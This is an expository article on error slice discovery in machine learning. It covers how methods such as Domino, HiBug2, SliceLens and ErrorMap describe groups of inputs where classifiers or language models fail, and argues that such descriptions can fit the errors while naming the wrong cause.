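# Explaining model failures from outside the model: error slice discovery and the faithfulness problem

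## What is an error slice, and what would explain it?

In error slice discovery, machine learning researchers look for groups of inputs on which a trained model fails unusually often, and try to describe what the inputs in each group have in common. Much of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier can score well on average and still do badly on one recognisable kind of picture, and whoever deploys it would like to know which kind and why. Many methods use a second model to generate the descriptions, without using information about how the first model reached its answers, so a description can fit the errors and still give the wrong cause.

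The standard example comes from chest X-rays. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) begins with classifiers for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) that based their predictions on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. These classifiers were often wrong on patients without a drain. Missing a collapsed lung in these patients is dangerous because the condition can be fatal if untreated.

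The case comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist visually reviewed the mistakes of an existing network for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team calculated the AUC for each group. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

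### The gap and the search

A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute, and an error slice is one on which the model performs markedly worse than on the rest. "Markedly" needs a number. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, take all the images of one true class, D, and the subset of them that belongs to some group, Φ, and define the performance gap as

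gap = (accuracy on D) − (accuracy on Φ).

The model underperforms on Φ if its accuracy on the group is lower than its accuracy on the class by more than a threshold τ. With τ = 0.2, the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points. The researcher chooses τ rather than deriving it from the data.

Researchers also differ on the baseline. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with everything outside it and require a 10-point drop. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares it with the whole population, while Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, compare it with its class and require an error rate at least 10% above the class's own. The class is the safer baseline when some classes are harder than others, because almost any group drawn from a hard class would look like an error slice when compared with the whole population.

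If a dataset recorded whether each X-ray showed a drain, finding the slice would take one line of code. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a plain-language companion to the Domino paper, points out that many chest X-ray datasets lack this label. They still do. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which studies the same drain problem in the CheXpert dataset, the researchers had to train a separate drain detector before they could set up the experiment. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the usual audit, which splits patients by recorded attributes, cannot detect failures tied to unrecorded ones.

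Eyuboglu and colleagues define the slice discovery problem in terms of a method that takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset and returns a set of functions, each of which decides whether an input belongs to one candidate group. The method succeeds if, for every true error slice, at least one function picks out that slice's members with precision above a chosen threshold. The classifier should not have been trained on this dataset, since a deep network usually fits its training set so well that few errors remain to study. The groups must also be coherent, meaning that their members share something a person would recognise. Without that condition, the problem would be trivial, because a method could put all the errors in one group with a 100% error rate.

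To group images, an algorithm needs a measure of similarity. This usually comes from an embedding, which represents each image as a vector so that similar images lie close together. The classifier's own activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an image, can serve as the embedding. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a crude version of this. They clustered the collapsed-lung images by activations taken just before the network's output and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

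That clustering recovered much of the split without any drain labels, but it didn't describe the two groups of X-rays it produced, so a person still had to look at them and notice the tubes. Many later methods use an auxiliary model for this, a second network that groups or describes the first one's errors. A common choice is CLIP, which places images and sentences in one shared space, so a program can find the sentence nearest to a group of images. Domino uses CLIP this way.

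### Where, what and why

The word "explanation" covers three different things here, and the literature slides between them.

One question is where the model fails. The answer is a set of inputs, or a group that someone can already identify. This is enough for some decisions. For example, Stanford AI Lab says that a children's hospital probably should not use a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients, whatever the reason for its errors.

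A description of what the failing inputs share, such as "no chest drain", is a stronger claim than a list of those inputs, because it covers every image that fits the words, including images the method never returned. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that is told its detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might send cars out to collect snowy footage or delay the launch in snowy regions, and that effort is wasted if the detector copes with snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on the images a method found often does no worse than usual on the full set of images that fit the description.

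A further question is why the model gets these inputs wrong, that is, what in its computation or training data produces the errors. One possible explanation for the X-ray errors is that the network treats a drain as a sign of disease. This would be a spurious correlation, an association in the training data between a label and an attribute that does not define the label. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists other examples, including pen marks beside skin lesions and patient position in COVID-19 scans.

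But the AUC figures alone do not establish it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave three reasons to expect better results on drained lungs: such scans were more common in the dataset, their labels were more reliable, and a drain is easy to see. Undrained collapses might also be smaller and harder for anyone to spot. In the benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues, a model may likewise fail on a group because the group is rare, because its labels are noisy, or because it breaks a correlation the model learned. Any of these causes could produce a slice that a person would correctly describe as "collapsed lung, no drain", but they need different fixes. For example, adding more scans of undrained patients would help with rarity but not with bad labels.

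Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained their own classifiers on CXR14 and CheXpert and found that the classifiers were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible. This held for men and women, and for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Small, subtle collapses cannot explain a higher score for a patient who has no collapse.

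The same study shows that an accurate description of a slice can suggest the wrong cause for its errors. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers for collapsed lung performed differently on male and female patients, even after training on equal numbers of each. This suggested an anatomical cause, but one team had tested breast shadows and ruled them out. Olesen and colleagues noticed that among patients without a collapsed lung in CheXpert, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Performance differed significantly between the sexes on a test set with the natural spread of drains (p < 0.001), but not once the team had equalised the share of drains (p > 0.1). Drains therefore seem to explain most of the difference, though a p-value above 0.1 does not prove that none remains, and the team acknowledges that its best and worst slices also differed in accompanying diseases.

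Some definitions of an error slice make it very easy to move from what a model gets wrong to why. Ghosh and colleagues define an error slice as the members of a class that lack some attribute and have a much higher error rate than the class as a whole. Anyone with labels can check whether a group meets this definition. But they then restate it as the model being "biased on" the attribute, which adds a claim about what the model uses that can't be settled by measuring error rates.

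### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a reason for each decision. The component is trained on reasons people wrote, so it learns to produce what a person would say, but nothing in its training ties the text to the computation that made the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding reason,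 and believes that the model used that reason.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Radiologists find "it looks for the drain" persuasive because they know that drains accompany collapsed lungs, and they would find it just as persuasive if the network ignored drains. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

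They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will always fail on some input, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for the use at hand. This matters more for slices than for single predictions, because one sentence has to cover dozens or hundreds of errors and may be right about most but not all of them.

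### Waterbirds

Medical images make poor test material because nobody knows for certain what a network learned from them. Researchers therefore rely on datasets with a planted flaw. The most familiar is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using two kinds of forest for land and a lake or an ocean for water. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water.

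In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report the counts below and the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each group. The official validation set balances the backgrounds, but they resampled theirs to match the skew of the training data.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,722 | 99.4% |
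| Landbirds on water | 184 | 155 | 83.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 44 | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 775 | 96.1% |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. The error slices are the two groups that break this rule: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Weighting the group accuracies by the validation counts gives a class accuracy of about 95.0% for waterbirds and 98.5% for landbirds. Accuracy is therefore about 20 points below the class figure for waterbirds on land and 15 points below it for landbirds on water. Both groups qualify as error slices with a threshold of 10 points. With a threshold of 20, landbirds on water no longer qualify, and waterbirds on land are almost exactly at the threshold. The accuracy for waterbirds on land is also uncertain because it is based on 44 images, 11 of them errors, so a single image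 changes it by more than two points.

The construction of Waterbirds determines *where* and *what*, but leaves *why* partly open. Images of waterbirds on land go against the correlation between bird type and background, and they are also rare (56 of 4,795 training images), so the accuracies alone cannot separate the two causes. The network also classified 129 of the 155 landbirds on water correctly. Water in the background may raise the risk of an error, but something else must distinguish the 26 birds it got wrong.

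Konforti and colleagues argue that existing methods typically produce explanations "disconnected from the model's inference process", which can therefore only approximate the true source of the errors. They propose working with networks that predict through named concepts instead. In the abstract, they write that disconnected explanations "may be inaccurate", but in the introduction they call them "thereby inaccurate and misleading". Only the weaker claim follows from the disconnection. The radiologist who spotted the missing drains never looked inside the network either, but Olesen and colleagues tested the suspicion by comparing scores and rebalancing the test set, and it has held up well. A sentence that an auxiliary model generates to describe a group of errors has not yet been tested in this way.

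## How do methods describe failures without looking inside the model?

Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) describes a classifier's errors in phrases. It embeds the images, sorts them into slices and picks a phrase for each slice. It recovered 36% of the planted slices in its developers' own benchmark. Most later methods keep some of Domino's steps and replace others.

### Domino, step by step

The first step is to run every image through CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. The encoders were trained on 400 million image-text pairs to map each image and its matching text to nearby points in a shared space.

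The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of hidden groups and estimates those groups from the data. Domino's version assumes that each image belongs to one slice, and that three things vary independently within a slice. The embedding z follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the slice's centre, the true label y follows one set of class probabilities, and the predicted label ŷ follows another. Fitting means choosing the centres, spreads and probabilities that maximise

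ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) · P(zᵢ | slice j) · P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ

where i runs over the images and j over the slices. An image adds most to the total when a single slice accounts for its position, its label and the classifier's prediction.

The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. At γ = 0, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone. At a high γ, it separates mistakes from correct answers even when the images look alike, and the slices may stop making sense to a person. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them.

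A simpler method would add each image's loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction was) to its embedding and run an ordinary clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often missed the underperforming slices, probably because the loss is only one number among the embedding's many dimensions. Spotlight, an earlier algorithm, searches directly for regions of high loss, but it can group false alarms with misses because both can have the same loss. Domino models labels and predictions separately, so it tends to separate these two kinds of error.

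Domino fits 25 slices and then ranks them by how much the predicted class proportions differ from the true ones. Suppose 90% of the images in a slice show waterbirds and the rest show landbirds, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" for only 40%. The score is |0.4 − 0.9| + |0.6 − 0.1| = 1.0. But if a slice held equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and the classifier mislabeled every image, the proportions would match and the score would be zero. Such a slice is unlikely, because Domino starts each slice from one type of outcome, such as waterbirds that the classifier called landbirds.

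The third step needs a list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the team completed "a photo of …" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they wrote thirty templates, had a language model fill the blanks, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. CLIP's text encoder embeds each phrase as a vector t. Domino then averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns

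the phrase t with the largest value of t · (slice average − class average).

The subtraction gives high scores to phrases that fit the slice better than they fit the class. Without it, the top phrase for a group of misclassified waterbirds would probably be some word for a waterbird. The method always ranks one phrase first, even if no phrase on the list describes the slice well.

Domino takes only predicted labels from the classifier, and uses them only in its second step. It would therefore produce the same slices and phrases for two classifiers that predicted the same label for every image, even if one relied on the background and the other on the beak.

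### Grouping first, describing afterwards

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call Domino and similar methods "slice-then-tag" because these methods form groups before looking for words to describe them. They differ mostly in how they separate the errors and where they get the words.

Bias-to-Text has the simplest procedure. Its developers, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take all the images of one class that the classifier got wrong, run a captioning network on them, and extract common keywords from the captions. For blond people whom a CelebA classifier labelled "not blond", one such keyword is "man". Uninformative words such as "bird" also turn up often, so a further step scores each keyword a with CLIP:

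score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images. "Bird" and "species" score near zero for the waterbird class because they match correctly and incorrectly classified images about equally well. "Bamboo" scores 2.85, presumably after some rescaling, since two cosines cannot differ by more than 2.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword, as evidence that the score measures bias. They measure that accuracy as an AUC over the CLIP similarities, which is the probability that a random correctly classified image is closer to the keyword than a random misclassified one (0.29 for "bamboo"). The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score and the AUC are both computed from the same similarities across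 the same two sets of images. They would agree closely even if CLIP could not recognize bamboo.

The keywords may also need interpreting. On Dollar Street, a collection of images of household objects from countries with different incomes, Bias-to-Text produced "cave" for misclassified wardrobes. Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in poorer countries often stand in dark places that resemble caves. For images with artificial frost, it produced "window" because the frost makes a picture look like a view through glass. A person can infer frost from "window", but the word reflects how the captioning model interpreted the image, and the way the classifier processed it may be quite different.

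*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) instead trains a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, to separate the images in a class that the original model got right from those it got wrong, using their CLIP embeddings. This gives a direction in CLIP space along which errors become more likely, and the method returns the candidate caption that best matches that direction. An image generator that works in the same space can also use the direction to produce images that illustrate the failures. If a class fails in two unrelated ways, however, the single direction may blend them.

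All these methods need true labels to identify wrong predictions. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use the model's confidence instead. They call low-confidence images hard and high-confidence images easy, cluster each set separately in CLIP space, and match every hard cluster with the nearest easy one. They then describe each hard cluster with sentences that fit it much better than its easy neighbour. This approach works with unlabelled images and with tasks other than classification, such as segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. However, it counts confident mistakes as easy. For example, it could count an X-ray of a diseased lung as easy if the classifier confidently labels the lung healthy because there is no chest drain.

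Their comparison with a similar but easier cluster is also stricter than Domino's. Domino compares a slice with the average of its whole class, so the phrase it returns may describe anything unusual about the slice. If two clusters both show waterbirds in forests and the model struggles with only one, "forest" is a poor description of the difference, but Domino could still return it if most waterbirds in the class appear on water.

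*FACTS* (2023) adds a stage before the clustering. According to *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it first trains a network with strong regularisation, which penalises large weights and here pushes the network to rely on simple spurious correlations. It then sorts the data into slices with a mixture model and names them using frequent words from generated captions. In one example, where birds usually appeared on grass in the training data, FACTS found the slices "bird in water" and "bird at sunset". It also found "birds in grass", but the network classified all those images correctly, so a user could discard that slice.

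Amplification makes faint biases easier to find. But the amplified network differs from the original, which is the one to be deployed, and its errors may be exaggerated versions of the original's errors or new ones. To learn about the deployed model, a user would have to test it on each slice.

### Naming the attributes first

Chen and colleagues object that slice-then-tag methods often produce incoherent groups. CLIP's space mixes many attributes, so a cluster may combine background, pose and lighting in a way that no phrase captures. They cite descriptions from earlier work such as "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal". They propose reversing the order, which they call "tag-then-slice". Their method first labels every image with readable attributes, then looks for combinations of attributes on which the model does badly. Each slice is then coherent by construction,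 provided the labels are right.

HiBug, an earlier method from the same line of work, asks a language model for attributes that might matter, labels the images with them, and groups images with similar attributes. According to Chen and colleagues, the simple prompts these methods use mostly produced attributes of the main object, such as its colour, and left out the background.

HiBug2 collects attributes more systematically. It prompts a multimodal version of GPT to describe how pairs of images from the dataset differ, which should reveal quirks of the data. It also prompts GPT for what could make the task hard in general, such as features that might make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. GPT then lists possible tags for each attribute ("standing" or "lying down" for pose), checks the list against a sample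 of the data, and assigns every image one tag per attribute.

The difficulty now is the number of combinations. With n attributes and at most m tags for each, the number of slices that use up to k attributes can reach

C(n,1)·m + C(n,2)·m² + … + C(n,k)·mᵏ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes from n. Ten attributes with five tags each give 16,175 possible slices of up to three tags, and more than 60 million if a slice may use all ten.

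HiBug2 builds slices one tag at a time and abandons any branch that falls below ten images. It can do this because adding a tag never makes a slice larger. If fewer than ten images show a bicycle at night, fewer than ten show a bicycle at night in the rain. Accuracy can't be used to rule out branches this way, because it can rise or fall when a tag is added. Chen and colleagues report that their search ran 510 times faster than a naive one.

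HiBug2 uses the failing model only after the search. It removes any slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice it came from, and ranks the rest from worst to best. Chen and colleagues note that the enumeration needs to run only once per dataset, however many models are being examined. This is efficient, but it also means that the descriptions for every model come from the same list, which was written without reference to any of them.

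A search this wide will also find some slices where the model does badly only by chance. If a model is right 95% of the time and makes its errors entirely at random, it has about a 1.2% chance of making three or more errors in a slice of ten images. Among 1,000 such slices, about 12 would show an accuracy of 70% or less. Real slices are often larger, which makes these flukes rarer, but the safest check is to measure the model again on images not used in the search.

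*PRIME* (2023) includes a check of this kind. It also tags the images first and then looks for combinations of tags on which the model does badly, keeping a combination only if dropping any one tag gives an easier group. Bias-to-Text looks for single concepts, whereas PRIME is meant for failures that become severe only when several concepts occur together. *PRIME* measured the accuracy drop on unseen images for groups defined by three tags and compared it with the drop when only one or two of those tags were required.

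A tag can be "needed" under PRIME's rule even if what it describes doesn't cause the failures. Dropping "night" from a description brings daytime images into the group, which raises the average accuracy, but nobody has brightened a night-time image to see whether the model then gets it right. Night-time images may differ from daytime ones in many other ways, and the tag would pass the rule if any of those differences caused the failures.

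### SliceLens and the move to guessing

Most of the methods above deal with classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector has to find every bicycle in a street scene, and it may miss only one. A caption of the whole street gives little information about the missed bicycle. Zhang and colleagues designed SliceLens (December 2025) for detection and segmentation.

SliceLens starts from hypotheses about how a model might fail. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as a bicycle at night. An image-text model captions individual objects in a sample of images, and the language model uses the captions to add hypotheses about problems specific to the dataset, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".

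The next stage tests each hypothesis. The method marks a region of an image and asks a smaller image-text model, Qwen2.5-VL, whether the region matches the description, yes or no. It reads off the scores z that the model gives to each answer and converts them into a probability:

P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the description picks out a real weakness, the detector's error rate should rise with P(yes). SliceLens fits lines to this relationship over several overlapping ranges and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest upward slope exceeds a threshold. In the bicycle example, errors rose with the match to "bicycle obscured by a person" but fell with the match to "bicycle at night", so the method kept the first description and rejected the second.

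This is a better test than measuring the error rate on all images with a given tag, because it allows for uncertain tags. But it still tests only association. Bicycles behind people may also be smaller or further from the camera, and if that caused the errors, the slope would look the same.

A hypothesis written in ordinary language can also express a relation between objects that a list of tags cannot. Zhang and colleagues compared 102 SliceLens hypotheses with 70 single tags, 2,083 pairs and 36,486 triples from an adapted version of HiBug. The hypotheses covered 90% of the expert-defined error slices, compared with 57% for the tags. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the hypotheses and judged whether they matched the experts' slices. A human judge, or a model from another family, would make the comparison more convincing.

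The prompts also give the language model hints. For Waterbirds, the task description mentions the pasted backgrounds, which makes "the background confuses the classifier" an easy guess. For another dataset, NICO++, the prompt lists all six contexts in which the objects appear, including "dim lighting" and "grass". An engineer who knows how a dataset was made would reasonably share such facts, but success with these hints is weak evidence that the method can find a flaw nobody suspects.

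### Language models that sort other language models' mistakes

A language model's answer usually contains more than a label, and may include a worked solution that a second language model can check for mistakes. Researchers have used such checks to list categories of failure, and *ErrorMap* is a detailed recent example.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts with benchmark questions that a model got wrong. An analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and quotes the relevant passage as evidence. It then identifies "the first major error that caused the prediction to fail" and gives it a short label. The method focuses on the first error because it often carries over into later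 steps.

The next stage uses only the labels. A language model groups them into categories, revises the categories as it reads more batches, and assigns each error to one. The process can repeat within a category to produce subcategories. The method resembles slice-then-tag in reverse, since each error is described before it is grouped.

The team applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets, sampling about 10% of the failures, or roughly 7,000 answers. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. Logical reasoning errors are the most common, followed by answers that leave out a required element, a type of error the team says researchers have largely overlooked. On three difficult benchmarks that mainly test reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as computation mistakes, miscounts and omissions.

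Knowing why a model failed is useful to anyone who reads benchmark scores. A model can fail a reasoning test because it drops a minus sign, and a developer would then do better to give it a calculator than to change how it reasons. The team also ran ErrorMap on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, and got a similar distribution of categories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further, however, claiming that benchmarks show when models fail and ErrorMap shows why. Their validation doesn't establish why models fail. To measure accuracy, they gave a judge model an error with its assigned category and a randomly chosen one, and asked which fitted better. The judge chose the assigned category 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a random alternative is often easy to reject. For almost any incorrect sum, "computation error" fits better than "inappropriate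 refusal", whatever caused the mistake. The team also reports that the categories covered 95.2% of the errors, which shows that the list is broad.

Explaining an error in a written solution still differs from captioning a misclassified bird, because the written steps form part of the input from which the language model produces its answer. A slip in line three is therefore a plausible cause of a wrong result in line ten. But a label such as "misunderstood the question" is a guess about why the model wrote line three. ErrorMap also depends on having steps to read, so it concentrates on tasks whose outputs contain interpretable content. A bare class label gives the analyst too little information.

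The categories may reflect the analyst's habits more than the errors. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning, tested this on its own list of eight error categories, which came from critiques by a single Qwen model. Gemma, a model from another family, critiqued the same steps, and its critiques fell close to the existing clusters (an average cosine similarity of 0.849 to the nearest centre). Rebuilding the categories from Gemma's critiques alone produced the same kinds of error, but in different proportions. So the list seems fairly stable, but a claim that 40% of errors are of one type may depend on which model did the sorting. The stability is also limited evidence that the categories are correct, since two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about why models fail.

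People can also check the labels. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can infer what a speaker implies. GPT-4.1-mini condensed the wrong answers of Qwen3 models into five recurring errors, such as taking a remark too literally or missing what the speaker wanted. Three people then labelled 40 of the errors without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (83.8%). This agreement measures whether a label is plausible to a reader.

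Park and colleagues also trained the models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead. If failing to make this comparison had caused the models' literal readings and missed intentions, the training should have made those errors rarer. Missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and literal readings from 30 to 15, while two other kinds of error, unsupported inferences and failures to connect parts of a conversation, did not decrease. This pattern supports the diagnosis better than the agreement figures do, but the counts are small and compare the model only before and after the full training. Similar training without the comparison step also raised accuracy, and without error counts for that training, it is hard to know how much of the pattern the comparison explains.

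*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses such categories to improve prompts. It has a language model "identify the root cause of each error", sort the failures into categories, and write advice for avoiding each one. The analyzing model gets the failing model's written reasoning and answer, so it has to identify root causes without any information about what happened inside the failing model.

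### What each method needs from the failing model

The table shows what each method takes from the model being examined and where the words in its failure descriptions come from. Spotlight is included for contrast because it works in the model's own embedding space.

| Method | Taken from the failing model | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Predicted labels | Fixed list of phrases, ranked by CLIP |
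| Bias-to-Text | Which images it got wrong | Keywords from a captioner, scored by CLIP |
| *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* | Which images it got wrong | List of captions, ranked by CLIP |
| Csurka and colleagues | Confidence, or errors if labels exist | List of sentences, ranked by CLIP |
| *FACTS* | Errors of a version trained to be more biased | Keywords from a captioner |
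| HiBug2 | Average performance on each candidate slice | Attributes and tags from GPT |
| *PRIME* | Accuracy on each combination of tags | Tags assigned to the images |
| SliceLens | Location of missed and false detections | Hypotheses from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| ErrorMap | Full text of wrong answers | Labels from an analyst model |
| Spotlight | Loss and activations | None; a person inspects the images |

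Of these methods, only Spotlight uses the failing model's activations to form or describe a group. Most need only the model's outputs and some way to tell which were wrong.

Because Domino doesn't look inside the model, Eyuboglu and colleagues point out, it works on models that a user can reach only through an API, a connection that accepts inputs and returns outputs. A hospital could use it to audit a classifier whose vendor keeps the weights secret. Methods like this also work across different model designs. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran the same procedure on photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used one pipeline for 83 language models. A method that reads activations would need access to each of those models and a way to compare their internal values.

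The output is also readable, and it can help repair a model even when nobody has established why it fails. Zhang and colleagues used the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to find similar images in a detector's training data, then retrained the detector with more weight on the groups where it did worst. Its average precision on bicycles, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further ordinary training on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. The two runs also differed in their training algorithm, so the description may not account for the whole gap.

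The auxiliary model requires extra work when the images aren't everyday photographs. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train image-text models on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, one of them on 89,651 pairs. They also took their candidate phrases from such reports, so Domino can describe a slice as having no chest drain only if a radiologist wrote something to that effect.

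## Why can a description fit the errors and name the wrong cause?

Most slice discovery methods know the failing model only through its predictions. Let E stand for such a method. It takes a set of images X, their true labels y and the model's predicted labels ŷ, and returns an explanation E(X, y, ŷ). If models A and B predict the same label for every image in X, then ŷ_A = ŷ_B, and so

E(X, y, ŷ_A) = E(X, y, ŷ_B).

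If models A and B make their mistakes for different reasons, an explanation that gives a single reason is wrong about at least one of them. Random choices, such as a clustering algorithm's starting point, can change the explanation between runs, but they can't make it depend on which model made the mistakes.

The argument applies fully to Domino and Bias-to-Text, but not to methods that also use activations or confidence, because those methods could return different groups for two models that predict the same labels.

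### Two models that fail on the same birds

This example is invented to make the tie exact. A test set contains 200 photographs of birds. Model A predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and model B does so whenever the bird is large.

| Photographs | Number | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large waterbirds on water | 80 | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Small waterbirds on land | 20 | Landbird (wrong) | Landbird (wrong) |
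| Small landbirds on land | 100 | Landbird | Landbird |

Both models classify 180 of the 200 images correctly and fail on the same 20. Those 20 are the only waterbirds on land and also the only small ones, so "on land" and "small" both describe a group with a 100% error rate, compared with 20% for all waterbirds. But model A fails because there is no water in the picture, while model B fails because the bird is small. Model A would therefore also fail on a large waterbird on land, and model B on a small waterbird in the middle of a lake.

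Domino's top-ranked phrase would depend on how CLIP represents the 20 photographs. It would probably be "on land", because the background fills most of a picture and a bird's size is hard to judge without something to compare it with. That phrase would be right for model A and wrong for model B. A user might prefer "on land" regardless of the ranking, because image classifiers often rely on backgrounds. That guess is reasonable, but it is based on experience with other networks and would be equally persuasive for either model.

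Konforti and colleagues report that about 94% of the birds annotated as "medium size" in the real Waterbirds images are waterbirds, so a network could learn to use size as well as background.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar toy case, in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It can use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, because stars and moons tended to appear in different places. All three rules do well on test images drawn from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on those images doesn't show which rule the network uses. People usually go by shape, but a standard fully connected network learned to go by location. A rule that counted pixels would do badly on a test set with randomised sizes.

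The tie between models A and B likewise depends on the 200 images. A would misclassify a large waterbird on land, while B would classify it correctly, so one new photograph of such a bird, or an edited copy of an old one, could distinguish the two models.

### Same behaviour, different computation

Trained networks often agree on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models from a single training procedure that had nearly equal test accuracy but behaved differently on stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a way to train such models on purpose and argues that all but the simplest tasks allow for them to some degree.

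However, two models with equal accuracy can make different predictions. If each gets 90% of the images right but they fail on different ones, Domino could describe them differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, reports a simulation that is closer to the case of A and B, in which 22 models of three kinds were trained on the same data. The models made almost identical predictions on familiar inputs but differed substantially on how the output responds when an input changes.

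Researchers who look inside small networks have also found that different computations can produce the same answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied modular addition, in which sums wrap around. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found networks that solved this task with an algorithm called the Clock. Structurally similar networks tended to use a different algorithm, the Pizza. A network's width and attention strength affected which of the two it learned.

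In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then searched each network for its smallest "circuit", a set of units whose activations, when copied in from a run on another input, make the network give that run's answer. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the Clock and the Pizza, since the same algorithm could be spread over two units in one network and three in another.

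For some pairs of networks, no choice of input would help. He and colleagues define a quantity D*, the information that each trial gives, at best, to separate a system from the nearest system for which a claim about its mechanism is false. An experiment that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the accepted risk of asserting the claim falsely. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. The team constructed two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match for every input at a particular delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay have D* = 0. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Models A and B are in the same position as long as nobody leaves the 200 images: running the set a thousand times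 would provide no evidence about which rule a model follows.

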